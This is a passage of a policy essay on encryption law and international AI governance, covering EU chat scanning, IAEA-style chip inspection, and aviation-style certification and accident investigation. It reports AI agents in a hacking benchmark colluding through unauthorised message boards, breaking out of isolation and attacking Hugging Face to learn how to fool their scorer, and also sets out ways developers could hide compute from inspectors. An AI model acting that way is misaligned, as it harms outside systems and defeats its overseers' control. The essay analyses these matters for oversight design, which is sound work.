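While the proposal stalled, companies scanned unencrypted messages voluntarily under a temporary exemption from EU privacy law, which expired on 3 April 2026. In July, a motion in the European Parliament to reject a replacement fell short of the 360 votes it needed, but members added an exclusion for end-to-end encryption. Governments accepted the exclusion on 23 July by 25 votes to one, with one abstention, according to tportal's *'Kontrola chata'*. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* points out that the exclusion also covers content an app is about to encrypt, which rules out client-side scanning. The new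 exemption lasts until 3 April 2028.

Negotiators have provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the permanent law too, but they still disagree about what else companies might scan. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that at least nine governments want to allow voluntary searches for known images, new images and grooming, while Parliament wants searches only for known images, aimed at particular suspects and approved in advance. Breyer (2026), a campaigner against the proposal, reported in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* that a session in late September ended without a deal. The next session is due on 8 December 2026.

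The Commission is pursuing police access separately. In its June 2025 plan for lawful access to data, it promised a 2026 study of technical options for encryption and better decryption tools from 2030 for Europol, the EU's police agency. The Commission says about 85 per cent of criminal investigations depend on digital evidence, but that figure includes unencrypted evidence. The plan does not itself oblige companies to provide access.

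### Similar laws in India, China and Australia

India requires large messaging services to identify who first sent a message if a court or an authorised official orders it. The rule covers serious offences, and the service does not have to reveal the message itself. WhatsApp challenged the rule in court in 2021, arguing that it would have to trace every message because it could not know which ones the authorities might later ask about. In 2024 it told the Delhi High Court that it would leave India rather than break its encryption. The rule had not been repealed as of November 2026.

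China's counter-terrorism law requires internet companies to help the authorities decrypt data. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to a local partner and began storing the keys in China. Apple already held the keys to ordinary iCloud accounts, so the move did not require a new back door, but it made the keys easier for Chinese courts and police to obtain.

Australia's 2018 law, which remains in force, lets the government order a company to build a new capability, but not to introduce a "systemic weakness". That limit restricts the law's use against services that encrypt everything end to end. Signal said it could not build a way into its users' messages.

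### What police used instead

Encryption hides the contents of a message better than it hides the fact that someone sent it. Phone companies know roughly where a handset is, and many apps keep records of contacts, times and internet addresses. This metadata can link suspects to each other or place them at a crime scene. But some services keep very little. Signal has answered American subpoenas with only the dates an account was created and last connected.

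Police can also search the phone itself, where the messages are readable. After a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would make it easier to guess the passcode on an attacker's iPhone. Apple refused. In March 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to open the phone and dropped the case before a higher court could rule. British police have a legal alternative, since a suspect who defies an order to unlock a device can go to prison.

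Hacking has produced the largest results. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and collected about 115 million conversations. By June 2023 the operation had led to 6,558 arrests worldwide, according to Europol. The FBI went further and secretly ran its own encrypted phone service, Anom, which gave investigators a copy of every message. More than 800 people had been arrested by the time the FBI revealed the operation in June 2021.

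These operations weaken the claim that encryption leaves police helpless, but they are expensive and took years to prepare, so a local force investigating one abuser cannot easily copy them. Hacking also gives governments a reason to keep software flaws secret from the companies that could fix them. In April 2017 an unknown group published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and a month later the WannaCry ransomware used one to lock computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. If the law required a company to build in access for police, the company could not close that opening even after criminals had found it, unless the law let it stop providing access.

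## Can AI development be inspected the way nuclear material is?

A trained AI model is as easy to copy as PGP was, but the thousands of specialised chips used to train it are physical objects that inspectors could count. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes proposals for an international agency that would monitor advanced chips much as the IAEA monitors uranium.

An inspection scheme for AI would work like nuclear accounting. Governments would agree on a rule, for example that developers need approval to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of compute. Anyone with a large number of AI chips would declare where the chips were and what they had been used for. Inspectors would check that the declaration was accurate and that no chips or work were missing from it.

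A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because running it does not use it up, and the longer it runs, the more compute it supplies. Inspectors would therefore have to track how many chips there were, how long they ran and for what purpose. Even so, compute is easier to control than data or algorithms. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: large training runs need a lot of electricity and equipment, governments can restrict access to the chips, and the number of calculations can be measured.

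AI does badly on both measures that Vaynman and Volpe use to predict whether arms control will work. A large data centre is easy to see, but outside observers can't tell whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. The same model can help both a bank's programmers and a military hacking unit. AI also has many cheap uses in business and the armed forces, which puts it in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", where a thorough inspection reveals more than governments will tolerate.

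Counting chips is an attempt to escape the dead zone. The agency would deal only with the largest users of compute, leaving most civilian activity alone. It would check how much compute went into a model, which is simpler than judging whether the model had a military purpose. Monitoring equipment that reported only "pass" or "fail" would also reveal less than a human inspector might see. Most of this equipment does not exist yet, but if the whole approach worked, AI would be in much the same position as nuclear technology, which is hard to judge from outside but which governments let inspectors examine.

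### How many chips does a forbidden training run need?

Suppose the agreed limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, about what an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, achieves in practice. A run lasting 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would need about 29,000 chips:

**10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds**

**2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips**

A patient developer could do the same work with about 7,900 chips in a year.

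A data centre with 29,000 such chips would draw roughly 29 megawatts (MW), so it would be hard to hide. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The table shows how the 100-day run would change if the chips stayed the same and the compute needed fell each year at an assumed rate of threefold or sixfold.

| Years from now | FLOP needed, falling threefold a year | Chips | FLOP needed, falling sixfold a year | Chips |
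|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 7.7 × 10²² | 22 |

Faster chips would reduce these numbers further. After four years, a run that needed a large industrial site would fit into a small building at the slower rate, or into a few racks at the faster rate.

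A fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore stop covering the models it was written for within a year. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above a lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, and imposes additional duties. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be trained with less than that threshold in a little over two years at the threefold rate, and in about 15 months at the sixfold rate.

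A fixed limit also becomes too broad as developers use more compute. Ansari reports that the amount used for the most advanced models has doubled about every six months.

Regulators could keep lowering the compute limit so that it still covers a particular capability. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that a panel of experts could run a broad set of tests and reduce the limit whenever a new model matched an older one with less compute. But every reduction brings more chip owners under the rules, including universities and small companies, and makes a violation easier to hide. The IAEA does not have this problem because, although specialists argue about whether 8 kg of plutonium is the right figure, the amount needed for a bomb does not fall by two-thirds every year, as the compute needed for a given capability does.

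Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, accept that no agreement could block a given capability forever. They would use inspections to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments could understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities became cheap. This aim is more realistic than permanent prohibition, but much less demanding than what the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of its members without nuclear weapons.

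### Which of the IAEA's tools would carry over?

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. She judged how technically difficult each equivalent would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would be willing to adopt it, and how soon they could. She discussed three in detail.

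She rates a database of open-source information as highly feasible. The IAEA's version automatically collects news reports, scientific papers, social media posts and other public material twice a day, and analysts then confirm or discard each entry. An AI version could gather model announcements, patents and shipping records for chips. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

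Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can already give the IAEA more information than their agreements require, such as details of uranium ore concentrate exports. AI developers do something similar when they publish "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Krawec would like them to add summaries of compute use, reports of misuse and announcements of any outside audits they take part in. However, a developer can leave out anything embarrassing.

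In a hardware inventory, a data centre's operator would list every chip, server and piece of networking equipment, just as a nuclear plant lists its material. Krawec does not consider such a list technically difficult, but she rates its prospects in the near future as low because no international body has the power to demand one.

These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much it would reveal. Nuclear safeguards are based on an inventory, which open sources help inspectors test. For AI, the supporting evidence is available now, but the accounts it should support do not exist.

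### Checking what declared chips have been doing

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into checking declared work and detecting undeclared work. For declared work, inspectors need to know whether the developer trained the model as it claimed and whether the model meets the agreed rules. For undeclared work, they need to know whether declared data centres have done other work in secret and whether there are any undeclared data centres. A cheat will exploit the weakest of these checks, so a scheme is about as strong as that check. The table sets out the main methods, largely following Baker and colleagues.

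| Method | What it would detect | What it could expose | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with spot checks | Chips missing from their declared place | Who owns chips, and where | Sales and cloud-company records, but no international register |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared chips on the site, tampering, hidden rooms | The site's layout and equipment | Cameras, power meters and ordinary inspection methods |
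| Re-running declared work | A false account of how a developer trained a model | Model weights, data and code | Research methods, but no computers that rival states both trust |
| Power sensors and network taps | Work missing from the declaration | Patterns of use; with taps, the data itself | Simple meters; the best taps need redesigned hardware |
| Security features inside chips | Which program and model a chip ran | Anything on the chip, if an attacker breaks them | Early versions, probably not secure against a state |
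| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever the employee knows | Programmes in other industries |

Physical inspection is the easiest method to start with. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that favours an international halt to advanced AI, thinks inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that most chips used for running models can also train them, so an inspector can confirm that the chips are there without learning what they are calculating.

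To check a training run, inspectors could repeat parts of it:

1. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the code and data used in between.
2. It declares these records in a form that keeps them secret.
3. Inspectors choose some intervals at random and repeat the calculations on computers that both sides trust.
4. If the new weights closely match the saved ones, the developer's account of those intervals is probably true.

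Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 intervals and falsifies 50 of them. If inspectors repeated 60 intervals chosen at random, they would have about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one false one, using 6 per cent of the original compute. But a developer might forge records that still pass when inspectors repeat the calculation. Baker and colleagues suggest extra tests for such forgeries, though they consider the problem unsolved.

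Re-running also requires the developer to hand over its most valuable secrets. To protect them, Baker and colleagues propose a shared facility. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers so it could trust the results. The inspected side would guard the building and control everything that left it, which ideally would be only a verdict. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a similar centre, together with simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres. Baker and colleagues list building even a small facility of this kind as work still to be done.

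Repeating a declared run cannot reveal a second run that the developer left out. For that, inspectors need an equivalent of the nuclear material balance:

**unexplained compute = what the chips could have done − declared work − verified idle time**

The margin of error causes the same problem here as at a reprocessing plant. In 100 days, a data centre with 100,000 of the chips described above could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If power meters and other sensors left 5 per cent of that uncertain, the operator could hide 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is too little for today's training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would be enough to train an equally capable model if the compute needed fell sixfold in a year, or threefold a year for two years. Baker and colleagues therefore think this kind of monitoring would be best suited to the early years of an agreement.

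Network taps might give a more exact account by recording some of the data that chips exchange, which inspectors could compare with the declared work. Manufacturers would have to redesign the connecting hardware before taps could record all the traffic between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement that records what passes through a data centre's link to the outside world. These records would be raw evidence for other checks, and the arrangement is not designed to find undeclared data centres.

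Chips could also keep their own records. Nvidia and other companies already sell chips with security features that can run a program on secret data and certify the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic. But according to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported that researchers found 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024 alone. A state with physical possession of the chips would have a much better chance of breaking their security than an ordinary hacker.

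Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those most useful for a treaty, such as meters built into chips, were the least developed. He cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, even at the table's slower rate, a model that takes 29,000 chips to train today would take fewer than 100. Ansari does not think the meters would have to be unbreakable. Like an IAEA seal, a meter would be useful if any tampering left a trace.

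*Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic and finds that many agreements could be verified without speculative technological advances. Some would probably still need major investment in new equipment, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Governments could begin with inspections and records now, but they would have to accept much weaker assurance than the IAEA gives about a power station, where the fuel can be counted.

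### Finding chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and asked which methods would fail first as forbidden models needed fewer chips. They concluded that inspectors could keep supervising known data centres and tracking new chips for some time, but would lose the ability to find hidden sites. Most of the proposals pay more attention to supervising known sites than to finding hidden ones.

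New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, they would have to search for hidden older chips only once, when the agreement began.

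That first search would be hard. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has used satellite images, building permits and company documents to locate data centres holding about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. Epoch also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

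If the first inventory missed 1 per cent of the world's chips, about 200,000 would be outside the system. That is enough for seven simultaneous 100-day runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, if each chip performs like the one in the example. North Korea's first declaration of its plutonium was false, but the plutonium carried traces of when technicians had separated it. Ordinary AI chips carry no comparable record of their past work.

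According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centres of more than about 10 MW (roughly 10,000 H100s), mainly by their cooling equipment. The 100-day run no longer needs a data centre that large after just under a year in the threefold case, and after about seven months in the sixfold case. A smaller data centre looks much like any other commercial building, and there are many more buildings to check.

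Employees may notice violations that satellite images don't show, and many people work on large models. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, with rewards for reporting violations and strict limits on what else an employee may reveal. These meetings need no new technology and could uncover both secret data centres and false declarations about known ones.

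Insiders have a mixed record of exposing secret programmes. Iranian exiles exposed Natanz, but the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme from 1973 that employed more than 50,000 people. The West learned of its scale only after a scientist defected in 1989, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies*. A government willing to threaten employees and their families can keep a very large programme secret, and an AI project may need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the programming.

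### What counting chips would miss

Inspectors who account for every chip still cannot stop someone from copying a finished model. Unlike stolen plutonium, a stolen model is not missing from its owner's stock, because the thief takes only a copy of the weights. Counting chips would still help somewhat, since a thief needs many chips to run the model for millions of users or to train a better one. It would do little to stop a small group from misusing a stolen or openly published model with only a few chips. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale uses largely outside their scheme.

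Algorithms are also easy to copy, and better ones make a fixed limit obsolete. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether organisations are keeping to limits on research itself, including methods for finding covert projects. It ranks them by informal judgements of their costs and benefits. Limits on research would require inspectors to look into what scientists are working on, which is far more intrusive than counting equipment.

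Defenders of inspection can point to chemicals, which also have many civilian uses. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors make routine visits, and a member state can ask for a short-notice inspection that the suspected state may not refuse. Wasil and colleagues contrast this with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections and failed to detect the Soviet weapons programme. They conclude that AI agreements will need strong verification. But biological work is harder to inspect than chemical work, which weakens the contrast. The United States rejected an inspection plan for biology in 2001, arguing that cheats could still hide. It was also concerned about commercial secrets.

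Limiting AI inspections to clusters of thousands of specialised chips would exempt home computers and most offices, but not cloud companies, whose chips in a single building may serve a hospital, a bank and an army. These customers would have to trust that the monitoring equipment could not read their data. Inspectors would still be unable to check some military uses, because they cannot track the AI inside a drone or missile as they can track a rack in a data centre.

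Compute is also only a rough measure of danger. A kilogram of plutonium has the same physical properties in every country, but two models trained with the same compute can have very different abilities, depending on their data and methods. Al Ramiah and colleagues defend compute as a warning sign that regulators can measure before there is a model to test. That supports using it to decide which models deserve a closer look, but not treating a model below the limit as safe. MIRI acknowledges that testers are struggling to keep up with what new models can do.

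Private companies, not governments, own most of the chips, but this is less of an obstacle to inspection than critics suggest. A private company also runs Japan's Rokkasho plant, and the Japanese government requires it to admit IAEA inspectors. Governments could place the same duty on AI companies. The cloud business complicates this, because a company in one country can rent out chips located in a second country to a customer in a third. Baker and colleagues would require cloud companies and host governments to report violations, so a failure to report one would count against them.

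Companies have more to lose from an AI inspection than from a nuclear one, because a spy who copies a model's weights has the finished product, while one who learns how a centrifuge works still has to build thousands of them.

A developer might also split a training run between many sites, and close monitoring of large data centres would give cheats a reason to do so. Thirty sites could supply the 29,000 chips in the example, and each would have fewer than 1,000 chips and use only about 1 MW. Training needs fast connections between chips, so MIRI suggests limiting the speed of those connections, but it warns that methods for distributed training are improving. As long as it does not exempt small groups of chips that someone could later combine, a chip registry would help more, because it covers chips wherever they are.

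A limit on training compute alone also misses the compute used to run a model. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it calculate for longer each time someone uses it. A company could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the limit, and then use several times as much compute to run it. Baker and colleagues would close this gap by accounting for all large-scale use of chips, including use after training. But inspectors would then be monitoring the everyday service that customers pay for, where most of the sensitive personal and business data is.

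### When the nuclear comparison has to be close

Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She found that the differences between the two technologies, which critics often cite to reject the comparison, matter much more for some purposes than for others.

Copying a particular institution or method from another field requires the two fields to be closely similar. An agency modelled on the IAEA would need something scarce to count, and many of the works Hatz reviewed express doubt that fast-changing software qualifies. Several focus on chips instead. Hatz notes that the comparison with uranium is still limited, because chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect, and because releasing a trained model's weights has no nuclear equivalent.

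Other uses of the nuclear comparison require less similarity between the two technologies. Some writers borrow ideas from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, to describe how rival AI powers might behave. Others look for warnings in nuclear history. One work that Hatz discusses notes that Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, and argues that AI developers should not put off safety research in the belief that secrecy will keep competitors well behind. Others point to 1940s proposals for international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities, which show that governments have seriously considered ideas that would normally seem extreme.

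Hatz is right that an analogy can be useful without providing a model to copy, but her selection of works probably makes this one look more useful than it is. She included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, which leaves out critics who dismissed the analogy without studying a nuclear case. Warnings drawn from nuclear history also depend on some similarity between the two fields. The lesson about Soviet spies applies to AI only if AI secrets leak for similar reasons.

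The case for a chip registry depends on a close similarity between AI chips and nuclear material, because it holds only if dangerous models continue to need large numbers of chips that few companies can make. The lesson of Iraq's secret nuclear programme requires much less similarity, because inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss a programme in the building next door, whether it enriches uranium or trains AI models.

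## Could AI be certified and investigated the way aircraft are?

Counting chips can show how much compute went into a model, but not whether the model is safe to release. Aviation regulators judge safety whenever they approve a new airliner. Some proposals for AI copy ICAO, which checks how well governments supervise aviation. Others copy national regulators such as the FAA, which check the aircraft and the companies. Aviation also has a system for learning from accidents, and an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how far AI is from having one.

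### Certifying countries, not companies

Robert Trager and his co-authors (2023), in *International governance of civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would judge governments and leave companies to them. It would work like this:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. Each government applies them to its own companies through licences and liability for harm.
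3. The IAIO checks each country's regulation and certifies the country if it meets the standards.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones.
5. They also stop selling uncertified countries specialised chips and other things needed to build AI.

A country might have to impose both trade restrictions to earn its own certificate, so each new member would add pressure on countries still outside. Trager and his co-authors name ICAO as a model, along with the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The table compares each part with aviation.

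| Part of the proposal | Closest aviation practice | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| International standards | ICAO's annexes | Governments do not yet agree on how to test AI |
| National licensing | National regulators certify aircraft and airlines | Most frontier developers are in just two countries |
| Certification of countries | ICAO's audits and the FAA's country ratings | ICAO publishes scores but does not pass or fail a country |
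| Import ban | EU bans on all of a country's airlines | An aircraft displays its registration; AI inside a product is hard to trace |
| Export ban | Sanctions on aircraft parts for Russia | Governments imposed these outside ICAO |

The import ban would help enforce AI standards, much as countries with valuable travel markets help enforce aviation standards. It would work best against a small country whose software firms sell abroad, and badly against one with a large home market, where firms could keep operating as Russia's airlines did after 2022. The United States and China have large home markets and most of the frontier developers, so an IAIO without them would mainly certify countries that build little frontier AI.

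Governments have not created an IAIO, though interest in an international body grew in 2026. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Twenty-two leaders signed it, but the leaders of the United States and China did not. Five days later Singapore proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that a convention would still have to settle whether countries would recognise each other's test results and whether an international body could enforce anything. Aviation handles recognition through Article 33 and enforcement through airspace bans.

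*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes something close to the export half of Trager's scheme. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. Other countries could join once they met its standards. But the coalition would also build AI-powered drones and defend its members, so it would be a military alliance as well as a safety regime. A rival power would have much more reason to refuse to join it than to refuse an ICAO audit.

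### Who would test, who could block and who would pay

Amodei's essay also calls for an American regulator modelled on the FAA. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

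Anthropic's legislative proposal gives outsiders a smaller role, according to the summary in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Developers would test their own models and have at least one independent evaluator review the results. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

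Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. The financial thresholds partly address that criticism by exempting small competitors. But a company below both thresholds could release a dangerous model without any review, whereas the FAA certifies airliners regardless of the manufacturer's size.

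In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, instead proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain, oversees American brokers, is funded by the industry and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI body would write the tests and run them with federal agencies and national laboratories. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States, wherever it was developed.

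The SEC might supervise this body too. It has no obvious expertise in AI, but Fortune (2026) notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators.

In September Amodei also made a more modest proposal, to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported.

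| | Amodei's agency (June) | Hassabis's standards body (July) | Embedded evaluators (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A government agency or authorised private evaluators; in Anthropic's summary, developers test and outsiders review | The body, with federal agencies, national laboratories and outside auditors | Outsiders working inside the company |
| Who can block a release | The government | Nobody at first; later, a failed test would keep a model out of the US market | Only the company |
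| Who pays | Developers, at least for the evaluators they engage | Mostly the AI industry | Depends on each agreement |

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says Amodei's agency would be able, from its first day, to block a release, although Anthropic's summary says policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. Hassabis considers the two plans compatible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, and they would be if his voluntary stage were short. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, doubts that voluntary rules are worth much. He has noted that comparable international bodies worked because breaking their standards carried real penalties, according to the South African site TechCentral. Aviation is consistent with his point, since a poor ICAO audit matters mainly when other governments act on it.

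The US government has already stopped a release without a testing agency. In June 2026 the commerce secretary placed two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls after researchers at Amazon bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign users, and because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The company argued that less capable rival models could do the same things. An agency with published tests would have given both sides a way to settle that dispute. However, TechCentral points out that Hassabis's plan would leave the export-control power in place.

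### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that can use software tools and carry out long tasks, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, the agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found they could leave messages in a shared software store. On 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

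About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer, which they expected to check how they had obtained each flag. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included such a check. Early accounts, such as one in The Decoder, said that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the exercises, but METR found that they had already worked out how to generate the flags, including those for exercises that were impossible to solve properly.

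This correction matters for choosing a remedy. If the agents had wanted the answers, OpenAI could have reduced the danger by hiding them better. Hiding them would not have helped against agents who wanted to study the scorer, but removing impossible exercises might have.

OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

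Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then investigated itself, with outside advisers and oversight from its own Safety and Security Committee. Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July that included lines of code. OpenAI also invited two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and interviewed nine researchers in some depth.

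The outsiders worked under tight limits. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not run the unreleased model that led the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Because the transcripts were so long, the outsiders relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. METR says it cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis was misleading.

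METR and OpenAI published their reports on 26 August. The table compares the process with the one that Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention prescribes for air accidents.

| | Hugging Face attack | Annex 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | OpenAI | A state's investigation authority, with the manufacturer as technical adviser |
| Scope for outsiders | Seven agreed questions, mostly about 7–13 July | Anything that may have contributed to the accident |
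| Evidence | What OpenAI supplied | Full access to the wreckage and records |
| Control of the text | OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report | The investigating state decides, after other states comment |
| Timing | 44 days after the attack, with no deadline | Preliminary report within 30 days; final report within a year if possible |
| Preventing a repeat | OpenAI's own plan | Recommendations to regulators and others |

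OpenAI did well on speed compared with India, which had still not published a final report on the Ahmedabad crash 13 months later. OpenAI also disclosed more detail than any American law required, according to Platformer. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

The larger gap is in what the outsiders could examine. They agreed not to study how the agents' behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how agents later broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. An Annex 13 investigator would treat these questions as central. OpenAI's own account covers some of them and acknowledges early signals that could have led to a faster response. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several. METR did not see OpenAI's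 account before publication and did not check it. The four-part plan for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* has therefore had no comparable public review.

METR also admits to a pressure that a government investigator with a legal right of entry would not face. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

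The country that should lead an investigation would not always be obvious. Under Annex 13, the state where the accident happens leads, but a computer attack can involve servers in several states. Both companies in this case are American, so the United States would probably have led. Australia would have had the better claim when an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on the Australian Medicare statistics portal, though the United States would have been entitled to take part. Australia's government reviewed that incident and found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data.

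### A registry for accidents and near misses

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a letter calling for an international body to keep a registry of significant AI security incidents. They want the registry to become public eventually, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The body would also set standards for containing advanced models, which developers would at first have to keep disconnected from outside networks. The scientists argue that voluntary commitments are not enough. A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

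METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. Amodei's plan includes a duty to promptly report safety incidents in his four areas of risk.

Aviation's history suggests that a registry should also accept reports of near misses. In 1974 a United Airlines crew narrowly missed a mountain, but the warning did not reach TWA in time. Warning signs also preceded the AI attack. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months before the attack, and METR notes reports of similar boards among other companies' agents. A registry that recorded only "significant" incidents might well have excluded a message board that had not yet caused harm.

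Pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because the FAA generally waives the penalty for unintentional ones. An AI registry would need to offer similar protection, since a company that reports a near miss gives competitors and people who might sue it information they could use against it. The protection should not cover serious attacks, which the victim may discover anyway, as Hugging Face did.

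### Testing a product that changes every few months

An airliner's design changes slowly. Airbus tested the A350 against a written code before EASA approved the design, and airlines may fly that design for decades. AI developers replace their best models within months and can alter a model after release. Hassabis expects the testing body he proposes to revise its tests about every quarter because models soon master the old ones. A certificate issued in January could therefore rest on tests that the body had dropped by summer.

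Aviation rules also reflect a century of crashes, whereas AI regulators would have to guess at many of the dangers. Amodei says this has already happened with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. He writes that a company given a fixed list of requirements is very likely to spend 95 per cent of its compliance effort on things that matter little, and to discover that the list left out some of the biggest risks.

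More testing would help only so far. Suppose evaluators run a model 10,000 times and never see a dangerous act. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, they would have had about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none:

**(1 − 0.0003)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05**

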